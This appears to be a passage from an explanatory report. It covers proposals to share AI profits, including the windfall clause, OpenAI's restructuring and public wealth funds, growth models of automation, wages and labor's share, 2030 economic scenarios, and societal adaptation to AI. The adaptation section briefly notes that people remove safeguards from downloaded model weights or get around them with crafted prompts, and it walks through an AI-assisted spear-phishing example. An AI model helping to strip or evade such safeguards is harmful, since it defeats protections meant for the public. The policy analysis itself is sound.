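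O'Keefe and colleagues had replies to the more obvious ways a firm might evade the clause. If a firm moved its profits to a subsidiary, the clause could count the profits of the whole corporate group. If it paid everything out to shareholders first, it would break the law, because a company may pay dividends only from what is left after accounting for its debts.

A firm might instead sell its AI to a company that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that this would leave shareholders worse off, because the sale price would count as profit. For example, if the AI is worth $3 trillion and shareholders keep a third after the clause, they get $1 trillion. If the firm sells the AI for $2 trillion, they keep a third of that, or about $670 billion.

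John Bridge, a law student who studied the clause under English law, found a gap in this reasoning. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, he described a large shareholder who privately believes that one of the firm's units has an 80 percent chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder pushes the firm to sell the unit to another company in exchange for shares in that company, which the firm then distributes to its shareholders. The sale price can be low because the firm's shareholders now own part of the buyer and will share in its later profits.

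The distributor could sue, but Bridge thought it would struggle to get an adequate remedy. An English court normally awards damages, money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The court would have to estimate the chance that the unit would have produced a windfall, and it awards nothing for a chance it considers "remote speculation". A judge who doubted that any firm could soon earn 1 percent of world output might award almost nothing.

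The alternative is an order of specific performance, which requires a party to do what it promised. English courts will not grant one if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the firm break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. They may also refuse because the clause is a promise to pay money, for which damages are usually adequate.

Bridge concluded that a rational firm would often break the contract because paying damages would cost less than keeping the promise, which is known as an efficient breach. Suppose a firm owes $371 billion, the distributor has a 60 percent chance of winning the full sum in court, and the legal fight costs the firm $5 billion. Refusing to pay has an expected cost of 0.6 × 371 + 5 ≈ $228 billion, about $143 billion less than paying, before counting any harm to the firm's reputation.

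Bridge's argument applies best to a breach before the profits arrive. He accepted that a court would have little trouble with payments already overdue, since the profits would be in the firm's accounts and the schedule would give the amount. The distributor's chance of winning such a case should be much higher than 60 percent, unless the firm had become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

He suggested several fixes, including a panel of experts to set damages and payment in a special class of shares, which courts treat as harder to replace with money. The contract could also state that a windfall is "realistic and reasonable to expect", which might stop the firm from arguing in court that it was remote speculation. Bridge thought a court would probably strike this out as a penalty.

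That wording would also undermine the argument under Delaware law. O'Keefe and colleagues defended the directors' decision by arguing that a windfall is very unlikely, but a shareholder could quote the contract to show that the directors expected one. A clause could instead say that the chance is small but real. This would be consistent with both arguments but would lead to smaller damages. Bridge, who shelved the project in 2023, warned that he might be making mistakes and urged a review by an experienced barrister.

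### Competitors, taxes and control of the money

Investors may prefer firms that have not signed, because those firms would keep more of any windfall. The clause could then put more generous firms at a competitive disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues answered that a firm could pay the distributor in shares instead of cash, then raise money by selling new shares with a prior claim on profits. This would help the firm only by ranking the distributor's claim below that of the new shareholders. They conceded that if a clause could not avoid creating bad incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

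O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a tax on windfall profits would often be more legitimate than the clause, and that governments might enforce it better. They preferred the clause in some circumstances because a national tax mostly benefits one country's citizens, while a contract can direct the money anywhere. They also thought that firms were more likely to accept a voluntary promise than governments were to agree on a global tax. They tentatively recommended that a well-designed, broadly legitimate global tax should replace payments under the clause, with an independent body to judge whether a given tax qualifies.

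*Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a "middle-ground approach" and adds a fairness argument for sharing the profits. Generative AI learns from text and images that people have produced over centuries, so sharing its profits would partly compensate them. This argument does not depend on anyone losing a job.

The clause would still leave the technology in private hands. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged this and left the question of control to others, but they insisted that the money should have accountable managers. They sketched three kinds of organization that could distribute it. The first is a fund whose experts would pay for the most effective projects they could find, such as programs against malaria. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, and its oversight board could include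 governments, development experts, elected representatives and AI firms.

These designs try to keep the firm's own leaders from controlling the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 forum post by Larks, argued that if a chief executive directed the donations personally, the clause would do little to make winning the race less attractive, because the winner would still decide how to spend a fortune. A commenter asked whether board oversight would solve this. The reply was that it probably wouldn't help much, because shareholders elect a traditional board to protect their own interests.

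### From promised profits to shared ownership

No AI company has publicly announced that it has signed a windfall clause. By 2019, O'Keefe had only pitched the idea informally at a few places, to generally positive reactions. He said at the time that GovAI intended to make the clause a "flagship policy investigation".

OpenAI's structure was the closest existing example. From 2019 its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in 2025 that the company would replace this arrangement with ordinary stock. He said the cap had made sense when it looked as though a single AI developer might dominate, but not in a world with many strong ones. When OpenAI completed the change that October, the nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent, with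 the right to more shares if the company's value rose enough.

Whether the public gains from this change depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the old caps had limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the caps would have left the nonprofit nothing, while a 26 percent stake would be worth $260 billion. If it were worth $5 trillion, the caps would have given the nonprofit $4 trillion, while the stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gave up part of the largest windfalls in return for a share of smaller gains. The change also supports the objection about competition, since OpenAI dropped its caps when it had more rivals.

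GovAI's research moved away from promises to share profits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 GovAI paper by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and others, compared three things that countries or companies could share: the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. Manning discussed this research on a Lawfare podcast, including the incentives that might lead states and firms to adopt each option.

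The windfall clause covers only money. Money can reach a country that lacks the electricity or skills to use AI, and sending it does not spread dangerous capabilities. But recipients still depend on whoever owns the systems. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people, especially outside rich countries, may miss out on AI's benefits, and that existing governance has no systematic way to share them.

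Manning and Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, rejected the clause more directly in a 2025 essay, *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, arguing that it would pay out too late. By the time profits were large enough to trigger it, the owners of AI might be able to evade their obligations. Most other people would have little leverage, because firms would no longer need their labor and governments would no longer depend on their taxes.

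The clause was meant to avoid this problem by securing agreement in advance. But someone still has to collect the money after power has shifted, so Huang and Manning's objection leads back to the enforcement problem that Leike and Bridge raised.

Huang and Manning proposed "predistribution", which means giving people income-producing assets and skills before inequality grows. Their examples include AI training, public access to computing power and a national fund that owns shares in AI companies. For instance, a trucking company might give shares to its displaced drivers in return for approval of its driverless fleet. They pointed to the GI Bill, which gave American veterans education and housing loans after the Second World War and helped create a large middle class.

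The GI Bill is a good precedent if people's skills remain valuable. If AI can do nearly all work, education will not earn people much, and only the ownership proposals will provide an income. Huang and Manning accepted that people might then live partly from the AI assets they own. Those assets also need protection, since a government too weak to collect a windfall payment may be too weak to stop powerful firms from diluting the public's shares. Owning the shares early still has an advantage over a promise, because the public would already hold them when the firms became powerful.

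They also cited Norway, which taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts the money into a national fund. That shows a state can take a large share of a windfall after private companies have found it. But an AI firm may be able to move at least some of its profits to another country, which an oil company can't do with an oil field.

By 2026, public ownership had become a mainstream proposal. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, though according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* it did not specify how to pay for one. Altman had separately proposed taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. A fund that received newly issued shares on those terms and kept them would own about 22 percent of a company after ten years. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-off tax of 50 percent of AI firms' value,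 also paid in stock.

Altman's levy would avoid several weaknesses of the windfall clause. It would start long before a firm earned 1 percent of world output, and it would not depend on firms volunteering. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered basing payments on market value, which is harder to understate than profit, but worried that a firm might then owe money in a year when it earned none. Altman's levy avoids this problem by letting firms pay in shares.

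The new proposals would benefit far fewer people than Bostrom's original suggestion, which would have paid everyone on Earth. Sanders wanted to give Americans a stake, and OpenAI's fund would pay citizens. A country with no leading AI firm would need its own way to tax the profits, or a separate agreement with the countries that have one.

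## Growth models and what automation does to wages and labor's share

The windfall clause and the later proposals for public ownership are meant for a future in which AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital. Growth models can show when this would happen and whether workers would also become poorer. Wages may rise or fall if AI greatly raises national income while labor's share of it collapses.

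Trammell and Korinek's review of these models has become more definite since 2020. In an early version, they surveyed a "vast range of possibilities" and tried to explain why the models gave such different answers. By October 2023, they thought the literature as a whole suggested that advanced AI would speed up growth by letting machines reproduce and improve themselves.

In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek now consider it a robust result that automating production would greatly speed up growth and push labor's share toward zero, while automating research alone might do neither. They also added a section on land and other resources in fixed supply, which matter a great deal for wages. The version on GovAI's website dates from February 2023 and lacks these changes.

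### Why growth and labor's share have been stable

The models have to explain Kaldor's two regularities, steady growth in output per person and a steady labor share. Many of them start from this production function:

*Y* = [(*AK*)<sup>ρ</sup> + (*BL*)<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *K* is capital, *L* is labor, and *A* and *B* measure how productive technology makes each. The parameter *ρ*, which is at most 1, determines the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). The elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. Economists call capital and labor gross substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, and gross complements if it is below 1.

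In a competitive market, workers earn what a little more labor would add to output. Labor's share is then:

*s*<sub>L</sub> = (*BL*)<sup>ρ</sup> / [(*AK*)<sup>ρ</sup> + (*BL*)<sup>ρ</sup>]

If effective capital *AK* grows faster than effective labor *BL*, labor's share falls when the elasticity is above 1 and rises when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the share stays the same.

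Trammell and Korinek judge that the elasticity today is no higher than 1. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that it is already higher. If they were right, growth should be accelerating and labor's share falling, but Trammell and Korinek side with the economists who see no clear sign of this.

When the elasticity is below 1, output can never exceed *BL*, however many machines there are. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has raised *B* by about 2 percent a year. This steady pace has held for the past two centuries but need not continue. World growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution, so it could speed up again.

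### Capital that can replace labor

Suppose an economy has one worker, so *L* = 1, and its output is:

*Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)²

This is the general formula with *ρ* = 1/2, which gives an elasticity of 2. The wage is 1 + √*K*. When *K* is 1, output is 4 and the wage is 2, so labor's share is 50 percent. When *K* is 100, output is 121 and the wage is 11, so labor's share is about 9 percent. The worker earns five and a half times as much as before, while the owners of capital earn 55 times as much.

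The table shows the same exercise for other elasticities. The production functions all start from the same output and wage, and *K* rises from 1 to 100 in every row.

| Elasticity | Production function | Output | Wage | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8*KL*/(*K* + *L*) | 4 → 7.9 | 2 → 7.8 | 50% → 99% |
| 1 | 4√(*KL*) | 4 → 40 | 2 → 20 | 50% → 50% |
| 2 | (√*K* + √*L*)² | 4 → 121 | 2 → 11 | 50% → 9% |
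| Infinite | 2*K* + 2*L* | 4 → 202 | 2 → 2 | 50% → 1% |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, labor's share rises to 99 percent because the worker is now the bottleneck. But that worker earns less than the one who receives 9 percent of a much larger output. Labor's share is therefore a poor measure of how well workers are doing, but a better measure of how much they depend on someone else's willingness to share, which matters for the later discussion of political power.

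An elasticity above 1 also changes growth, because output eventually becomes roughly *AK*. If people save a fraction *s* of output, capital grows at the rate *sA*, even without population growth or new technology. For example, if each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and people save a fifth of it, capital grows by 10 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear. Firms would then have good reason to improve machines instead of the tools that workers use, since labor would no longer limit production. If *A* keeps rising, the growth rate also keeps rising.

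People might save less as they get richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Trammell and Korinek found one way for rapid growth to coexist with a stable labor share. Machines might build more machines without human help, while consumer goods still require people. If the elasticity in the consumer sector is exactly 1, consumption grows quickly and workers keep a constant share of it. If it is below 1, labor still limits consumption. They set this possibility aside because it requires such a precise value.

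### Automating one task after another

An elasticity is a summary of many separate decisions about who or what does each job. Task-based models describe those decisions directly. In the version that Trammell and Korinek take from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, output requires a range of tasks that complement one another, as a restaurant needs both cooking and serving. Machines can do a fraction *b* of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. If capital is plentiful, people leave the automated tasks to machines, and output is:

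*Y* = [*b*(*K*/*b*)<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *b*)(*L*/(1 − *b*))<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with *ρ* < 0

In this model, automation works like an improvement in labor rather than in machines, because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while abundant capital handles the others. With *ρ* = −1, effective labor grows by about 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Two centuries of automation could therefore have produced the steady growth that Kaldor observed.

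But wages can fall if automation advances faster than capital accumulates. With *ρ* = −1, labor fixed at *L* = 1 and capital fixed at *K* = 9, raising the share of tasks machines can do from 50 to 70 percent increases output from 3.6 to 6.9 and the wage from 3.2 to 4.3. At 90 percent, output rises to 10 but the wage falls to 1. Labor's share of output falls from 90 percent to 62 percent and then to 10 percent.

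The reason lies in the condition that keeps people and machines apart:

*K*/*b* ≥ *L*/(1 − *b*)

There must be at least as much capital for each automated task as there is labor for each remaining task. At 90 percent automation these amounts are equal, and workers are so crowded into the remaining tasks that another worker adds no more to output than another unit of capital. If capital (*K*) had grown to 99 by then, the wage would be about 30. Fast automation is therefore more dangerous to wages than slow automation, even if both automate the same share of tasks, because capital has less time to grow.

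Korinek and Donghyun Suh found a similar rise and fall when they fitted a model of this kind to economic data and let machines take over every task within a finite time. Trammell and Korinek think the initial rise is robust. They are less sure of the fall, because nobody can observe the technology terms directly, and other values that fit the same data give a different wage after full automation.

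People may also invent new tasks. There were no web developers a century ago, and such jobs have partly made up for the ones that machines took. Trammell and Korinek agree that simple projections from today's list of tasks may make full automation look closer than it is, but they argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Once machines have all of them, machines can do the new tasks too. That seems right about the end point, but it leaves open how long new tasks could keep people employed before then.

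### Full automation of production

When machines can do everything people can do, capital and labor become perfect substitutes:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

If machines are perfect substitutes for labor, labor's share is *BL*/(*AK* + *BL*), which falls toward zero as capital accumulates. The wage is *B*, so it stagnates unless technology makes people themselves more productive. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes, wages rise rapidly, because each additional machine makes human work a little more valuable.

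Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade. Some workers may lose, but the existing population's total wages must rise.

This reassuring result holds when capital simply becomes more abundant or more productive. Wages can fall if better robots draw capital away from the equipment that workers use. Suppose that robots alone produce some goods, while people with equipment produce others:

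*Y* = *A*(1 − *z*)*K* + (*zK*)<sup>α</sup>(*BL*)<sup>1−α</sup>

Here *z* is the share of capital used as workers' equipment. When *A* rises, owners earn more from robots, so they invest less in equipment. A warehouse owner, for instance, might buy robots instead of replacing forklifts. Wages then rise only if *B* grows faster than *α*/(1 − *α*) times the growth rate of *A*. If *α* is one third, *B* has to grow more than half as fast as *A*, and the wage falls by 29 percent if *A* doubles while *B* does not change.

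Full automation could also arrive without a sudden breakthrough in AI. As wages rise, even expensive robots become worth building. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds *α*/(1 − *α*) times the cost of a robot that can do one person's work. With *α* at one third and a $1 million robot, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it would be very hard to permanently steer technology so that both growth and labor's share stay well above zero.

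People might still want some services from other people. Korinek has suggested childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI. Horses and sailboats are a rough precedent, since engines replaced them in most uses but spending on them never fell close to zero. The precedent is only mildly comforting, because people need enough income to live on. Economic theory can't determine what people would pay for such services.

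### How scarce land can make wages fall

The models above assume that doubling capital and labor doubles output. That fails if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor *W*:

*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>α</sup> *W*<sup>1−α</sup>

Here *F*(*K*, *L*) combines capital and labor, and 1 − *α* is landowners' share of income. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, adding a machine is like adding a farmhand to the same field, so every farmhand contributes less.

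For example, suppose *Y* = (*K* + *L*)<sup>0.95</sup>*W*<sup>0.05</sup>, with one worker and one unit of land. Raising *K* from 1 to 100 multiplies output by more than 40 but lowers the wage by 18 percent. If capital keeps growing and technology improves only machines, the wage keeps falling toward zero. If technology improves machines and people equally, the wage eventually stagnates.

The result depends heavily on how well machines substitute for people. When all technical progress goes into capital, wages rise only if *α* is greater than *ρ*. With a land share of 5 percent, that means wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution is above 20. With the same land share, the wage in the earlier square-root example would still more than quadruple. Land is therefore a serious threat to wages if machines can replace people almost perfectly, but a minor one if people keep even a modest advantage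 in some kinds of work.

A scarce skill can play the same role as land. If machines replace unskilled workers but need people with a particular skill, income shifts to those who have it. Others can share in the gain only if they can learn it. But AI could also narrow differences in pay. Studies have found that it reduces differences in productivity in coding, customer service and writing, but widens them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

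### Automating research

AI could also speed up growth by producing ideas. The usual model starts from the observation that progress gets harder:

*g*<sub>A</sub> ∝ *A*<sup>−β</sup>*L*<sup>λ</sup>

Here *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of technology, *β* measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances, and *λ* measures how much additional researchers help. Technology then grows in the long run only if the number of researchers does.

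If capital can replace researchers, it takes the place of *L* in this equation. But the capital stock grows with output, and output grows with technology, so the equation becomes:

*g*<sub>A</sub> ∝ *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>*L*<sup>λ</sup>

If *λ* is greater than *β*, each advance speeds up the next, and growth explodes. If *λ* is smaller, growth slows again unless the population keeps growing. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated *λ*/*β* at about one third for the economy as a whole. On that estimate, with the population growing by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run technological growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

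The immediate effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has been doubling every ten months. Even a temporary surge in research could have permanent effects if it produced machines that could automate everything else.

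The ratio may also be higher for AI research than for research in general. Computer chips have doubled in efficiency about every 18 months, while the research workforce behind them has grown only a fifth as fast, which suggests a ratio of about 5. Estimates for software are also above 1. AI systems doing research could work as one large, closely connected system, without the slow communication between human researchers. A laboratory could also run many copies of its best model, though allowing for this raises the estimated economy-wide ratio only to about three fifths.

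Several things could still prevent an explosion:

- Some experiments have to happen one after another, so more researchers would not make them finish sooner.
- Researchers may need information that only comes from using products in the real world.
- Faster invention shortens the time in which an inventor can profit before someone produces a better version, which reduces the incentive to invest.

If AI automates research but production still needs people, wages rise with technology and workers probably keep a positive share of income. The extreme outcomes come from automating both research and production. If output is proportional to *AK*<sup>α</sup> and machines do the research, growth explodes when *λ*/(1 − *α*) is greater than *β*. If *λ*/*β* is one third, *α* must be above two thirds. Full automation of production raises *α* to 1, or to about 0.95 if land matters, so the condition holds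 easily.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the dispute over bottlenecks

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less from AI. According to the notes to Phillips and Korinek's podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?* (2026), he estimated that it would add only about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, or roughly 0.7 percent to output over ten years. He multiplied the share of jobs that AI is likely to affect by the fraction of those jobs' tasks that AI could do and by the productivity gain on each task.

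Korinek replied that this was a reasonable description of AI in 2024 but that it left out how quickly AI has improved since then and how AI could speed up its own development. He has modeled three feedback loops with Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The loops run through software, hardware and general technology, and they reinforce one another and can offset the growing difficulty of research.

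The first part of this reply is stronger than the second, because anyone can redo Acemoglu's multiplication with newer figures, and larger figures give a larger answer. The second part relies on feedback loops that depend on how hard research becomes as it advances, and estimates of that range from a ratio of one third to 5.

Tasks that resist automation are a more basic obstacle. In the task model with *ρ* = −1 and one worker, output can never exceed 1/(1 − *b*)², no matter how many machines there are. This limit is 100 if machines can do 90 percent of tasks and 10,000 if they can do 99 percent. Because the limit depends so heavily on the last few tasks, progress on the first 90 percent is weak evidence that an explosion is near. Trammell and Korinek's point about the finite range of human abilities implies that the limit should eventually disappear, but they accept that robotics has advanced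 more slowly than AI for mental work.

They are less worried about natural resources, which receive less than 5 percent of income. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If land receives 5 percent of income and technology improves by 1 percent a year, full automation could still raise long-run growth from 1.5 to 20 percent a year. Shortages could be a bigger problem in the short run, because firms find it much harder to replace energy over a few years than over a few decades.

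Slow adoption could delay all of this. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark predicted that AI would get "really, really good" but spread through the economy more slowly. Korinek, who now leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, pointed out in the same report that AI nobody uses has no economic effect. Slow adoption also leaves more time for capital to accumulate, which protects wages in the task model.

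Economic data up to 2025 showed no sign of a growth explosion. Using tests that the economist William Nordhaus proposed, Trammell and Korinek reported that capital and labor were still complements, growth was not rising, and information technology's share of capital was not rising sharply. They added that an explosion driven by research might give almost no warning in such data. This is a fair point, but it also means that ordinary statistics can do little to confirm or refute the theory in advance.

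### Three scenarios for 2030

The long-run models do not give dates, but in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what different rates of progress would mean for the United States by the start of 2030. Anthropic's institute published the study as a working paper in September.

The paper is best read as a continuation of the growth review by one of its authors, not as GovAI's work. In *Transformative AI*, the slides for his June keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) listed his affiliations as the University of Virginia, its EconTAI initiative and the Anthropic Institute. The paper carries the usual statement that the views are the authors' own, but Anthropic sells the technology in question, and the authors used data on how people use its Claude models to estimate how much work AI can already reach.

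The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of them. All other occupations, such as construction and nursing assistance, are out of AI's direct reach until 2030. Tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of 0.5. To a first approximation, AI raises total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined, by:

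Δ ln TFP ≈ *s*<sub>L</sub> × *m* × *d* × *a*

Here *s*<sub>L</sub> is labor's initial share, *m* is the fraction of tasks AI can affect, *d* is how often people use AI for those tasks, and *a* is the log gain from each use. This is close to Acemoglu's method. In the middle scenario the result is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. Output rises by more than that because firms also invest in more capital.

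Two further assumptions determine how much work people lose: the share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and the number of new human tasks that appear for every task AI takes over. When AI replaces a worker on a task, the whole wage for that task goes to capital, even if the employer saves very little. Displaced workers then have to look for jobs, often in occupations where they have no experience.

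| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
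| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

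In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, since 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger is about 60 percent of the original economy. Owners of capital receive the entire gain. Among workers, electricians and others outside AI's reach earn much more, while office workers lose both wages and jobs. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They point out that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent.

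They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, so it was performing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. By 2030, that figure would have to roughly triple in the modest scenario, rise about ninefold in the substantial one, and more than twentyfold in the extreme one. Such growth is possible for software, but most earlier technologies spread far more slowly.

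The modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, so the gap between his estimate and the optimists' is mainly due to different assumptions about how much work AI can do, how often people use it and how much it helps. The feedback from research that Korinek stressed in his reply hardly matters before 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, AI-assisted research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent, because the gains take decades to build up and physical tasks still hold research back. The paper describes this as a likely lower bound, since its model leaves out some ways AI could improve AI.

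The wage results depend heavily on how much the capital stock grows when the return to capital rises. The paper assumes that it grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the rental price. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old price, the wage would be 30 percent higher. Five years of saving at historical rates would suggest a response smaller than 3 percent. The paper justifies the higher figure on the grounds that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

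Workers can also lose out if AI is widespread but not very useful. One variant combines the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's disruption and a capital stock that responds slowly. GDP is 7.2 percent higher, but compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, because employers save too little to make up for what workers lose.

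The unemployment forecast depends on how quickly pay adjusts. In the model, half the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the wage at which employers would hire everyone closes each year. If pay adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6 percent, but their wage would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay hardly moved, their wage would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be out of work.

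Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticized the model for calculating output only from what the economy can produce. If many people lose their incomes, they spend less, and firms that can't sell their products lay off more people. The researchers acknowledge this omission. They also assume that a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, although studies of earlier layoffs found lasting earnings losses. Both simplifications probably make the extreme scenario look milder than it would be. The effect of leaving out advances in robotics is less clear, because robots would add to growth but also threaten the occupations that gain most in the model.

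The paper also runs the model on survey answers from 10,980 American adults, who were asked in August 2026 what they expected from AI. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI. These results are evidence of public opinion, but only weak evidence of what AI will do. Respondents disagreed widely, and about 30 percent expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

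The three scenarios look much alike until the end of 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how rapidly AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity. A recession or another shock in the meantime could make that harder to judge.

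## Societal adaptation to AI that has already spread

The growth models assume that AI spreads and are used to project the effects on output and wages. Bernardi and colleagues also assumed that it spreads, but they asked how people could reduce the harm. They contrasted adaptation with "capability-modifying interventions", which change the AI systems that developers build or limit who can use them. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or offer it only through an online service that the developer can monitor. A firm that teaches its staff to recognize fraudulent emails is adapting, because the model that writes the emails remains just as capable and widespread.

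Climate policy has a similar division between mitigation, such as cutting emissions, and adaptation, such as building sea walls. Bernardi and colleagues cited an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 percent of climate finance. They had no comparable figure for AI, but they thought that efforts to manage the most advanced systems focused mainly on capabilities. They wanted much more adaptation alongside those efforts.

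### Why limits on capabilities get harder to enforce

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. In the January 2025 revision of their paper, Bernardi and colleagues cited an estimate that 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

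A government could monitor 29 organizations, but the group able to build a model above a fixed level of capability keeps growing and may one day include private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues thought overseeing them all would be impractical and undesirable. Rules for only the most capable models at any given time would be easier to enforce, but they would gradually stop covering older models that are still dangerous.

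Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out because they can make a product worse. People who can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can often remove the safeguards cheaply, and others get around them with carefully written prompts. Weights can also leak, as Meta's Llama model did a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

Even a limit that works can block good uses along with bad ones, because both can rely on the same knowledge. A model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a medical student or a vaccine researcher. Adaptation can ease this tradeoff. If the companies that make DNA to order refused to produce dangerous sequences, a developer could let its model answer more questions about viruses without adding as much risk.

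The argument is stronger for capabilities that many developers can already reproduce than for new ones, which only a few companies can afford to build. Bernardi and colleagues accepted this and still considered limits on capabilities crucial while developers keep building more advanced systems.

### From a new capability to harm

Bernardi and colleagues divided the path from a new AI system to its consequences into five steps and identified a kind of intervention that can come just before each. Their running example was spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent emails tailored to particular people.

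| Step | What happens in the example | What could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing emails | Development intervention: train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to many users, including criminals | Diffusion intervention: release it in stages, or only through a monitored service |
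| Use | A criminal uses it to write to a weapons manufacturer's staff | **Avoidance:** make staff contact details harder to find, and punish offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee believes an email, and the criminal gets into the company's files | **Defense:** train staff, flag suspicious emails, and let very few people open sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells weapon designs to a foreign state | **Remedy:** plant misleading documents among the files, and discourage staff with the necessary know-how from working for that state |

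The last three kinds are adaptation. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it comes after the crime, because it works mainly by deterring others. Remedies can sometimes cancel the damage completely. A worker who loses a job to AI could end up better off financially if the compensation exceeded the lost pay, although how well workers could cope without such help is a separate question.

A rough formula shows how the three kinds of adaptation combine:

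expected harm = *n* × *p* × *c*

Here *n* is the number of harmful attempts, *p* is the chance that each succeeds, and *c* is the average cost of a success. Avoidance lowers *n*, defense lowers *p*, and remedy lowers *c*. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Halving all three numbers reduces it to $1.25 million. If cheaper AI then triples the number of attempts, the harm rises to $3.75 million, still well below the original figure.

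Adaptation can therefore more than make up for wider access, at least when several partial measures are available and no single attempt is catastrophic. But the formula treats the three numbers as independent, even though attackers respond to defenses. Some would give up if fewer attempts succeeded, while others would send more emails or look for a weaker target.

### Elections, infrastructure and decisions handed to AI

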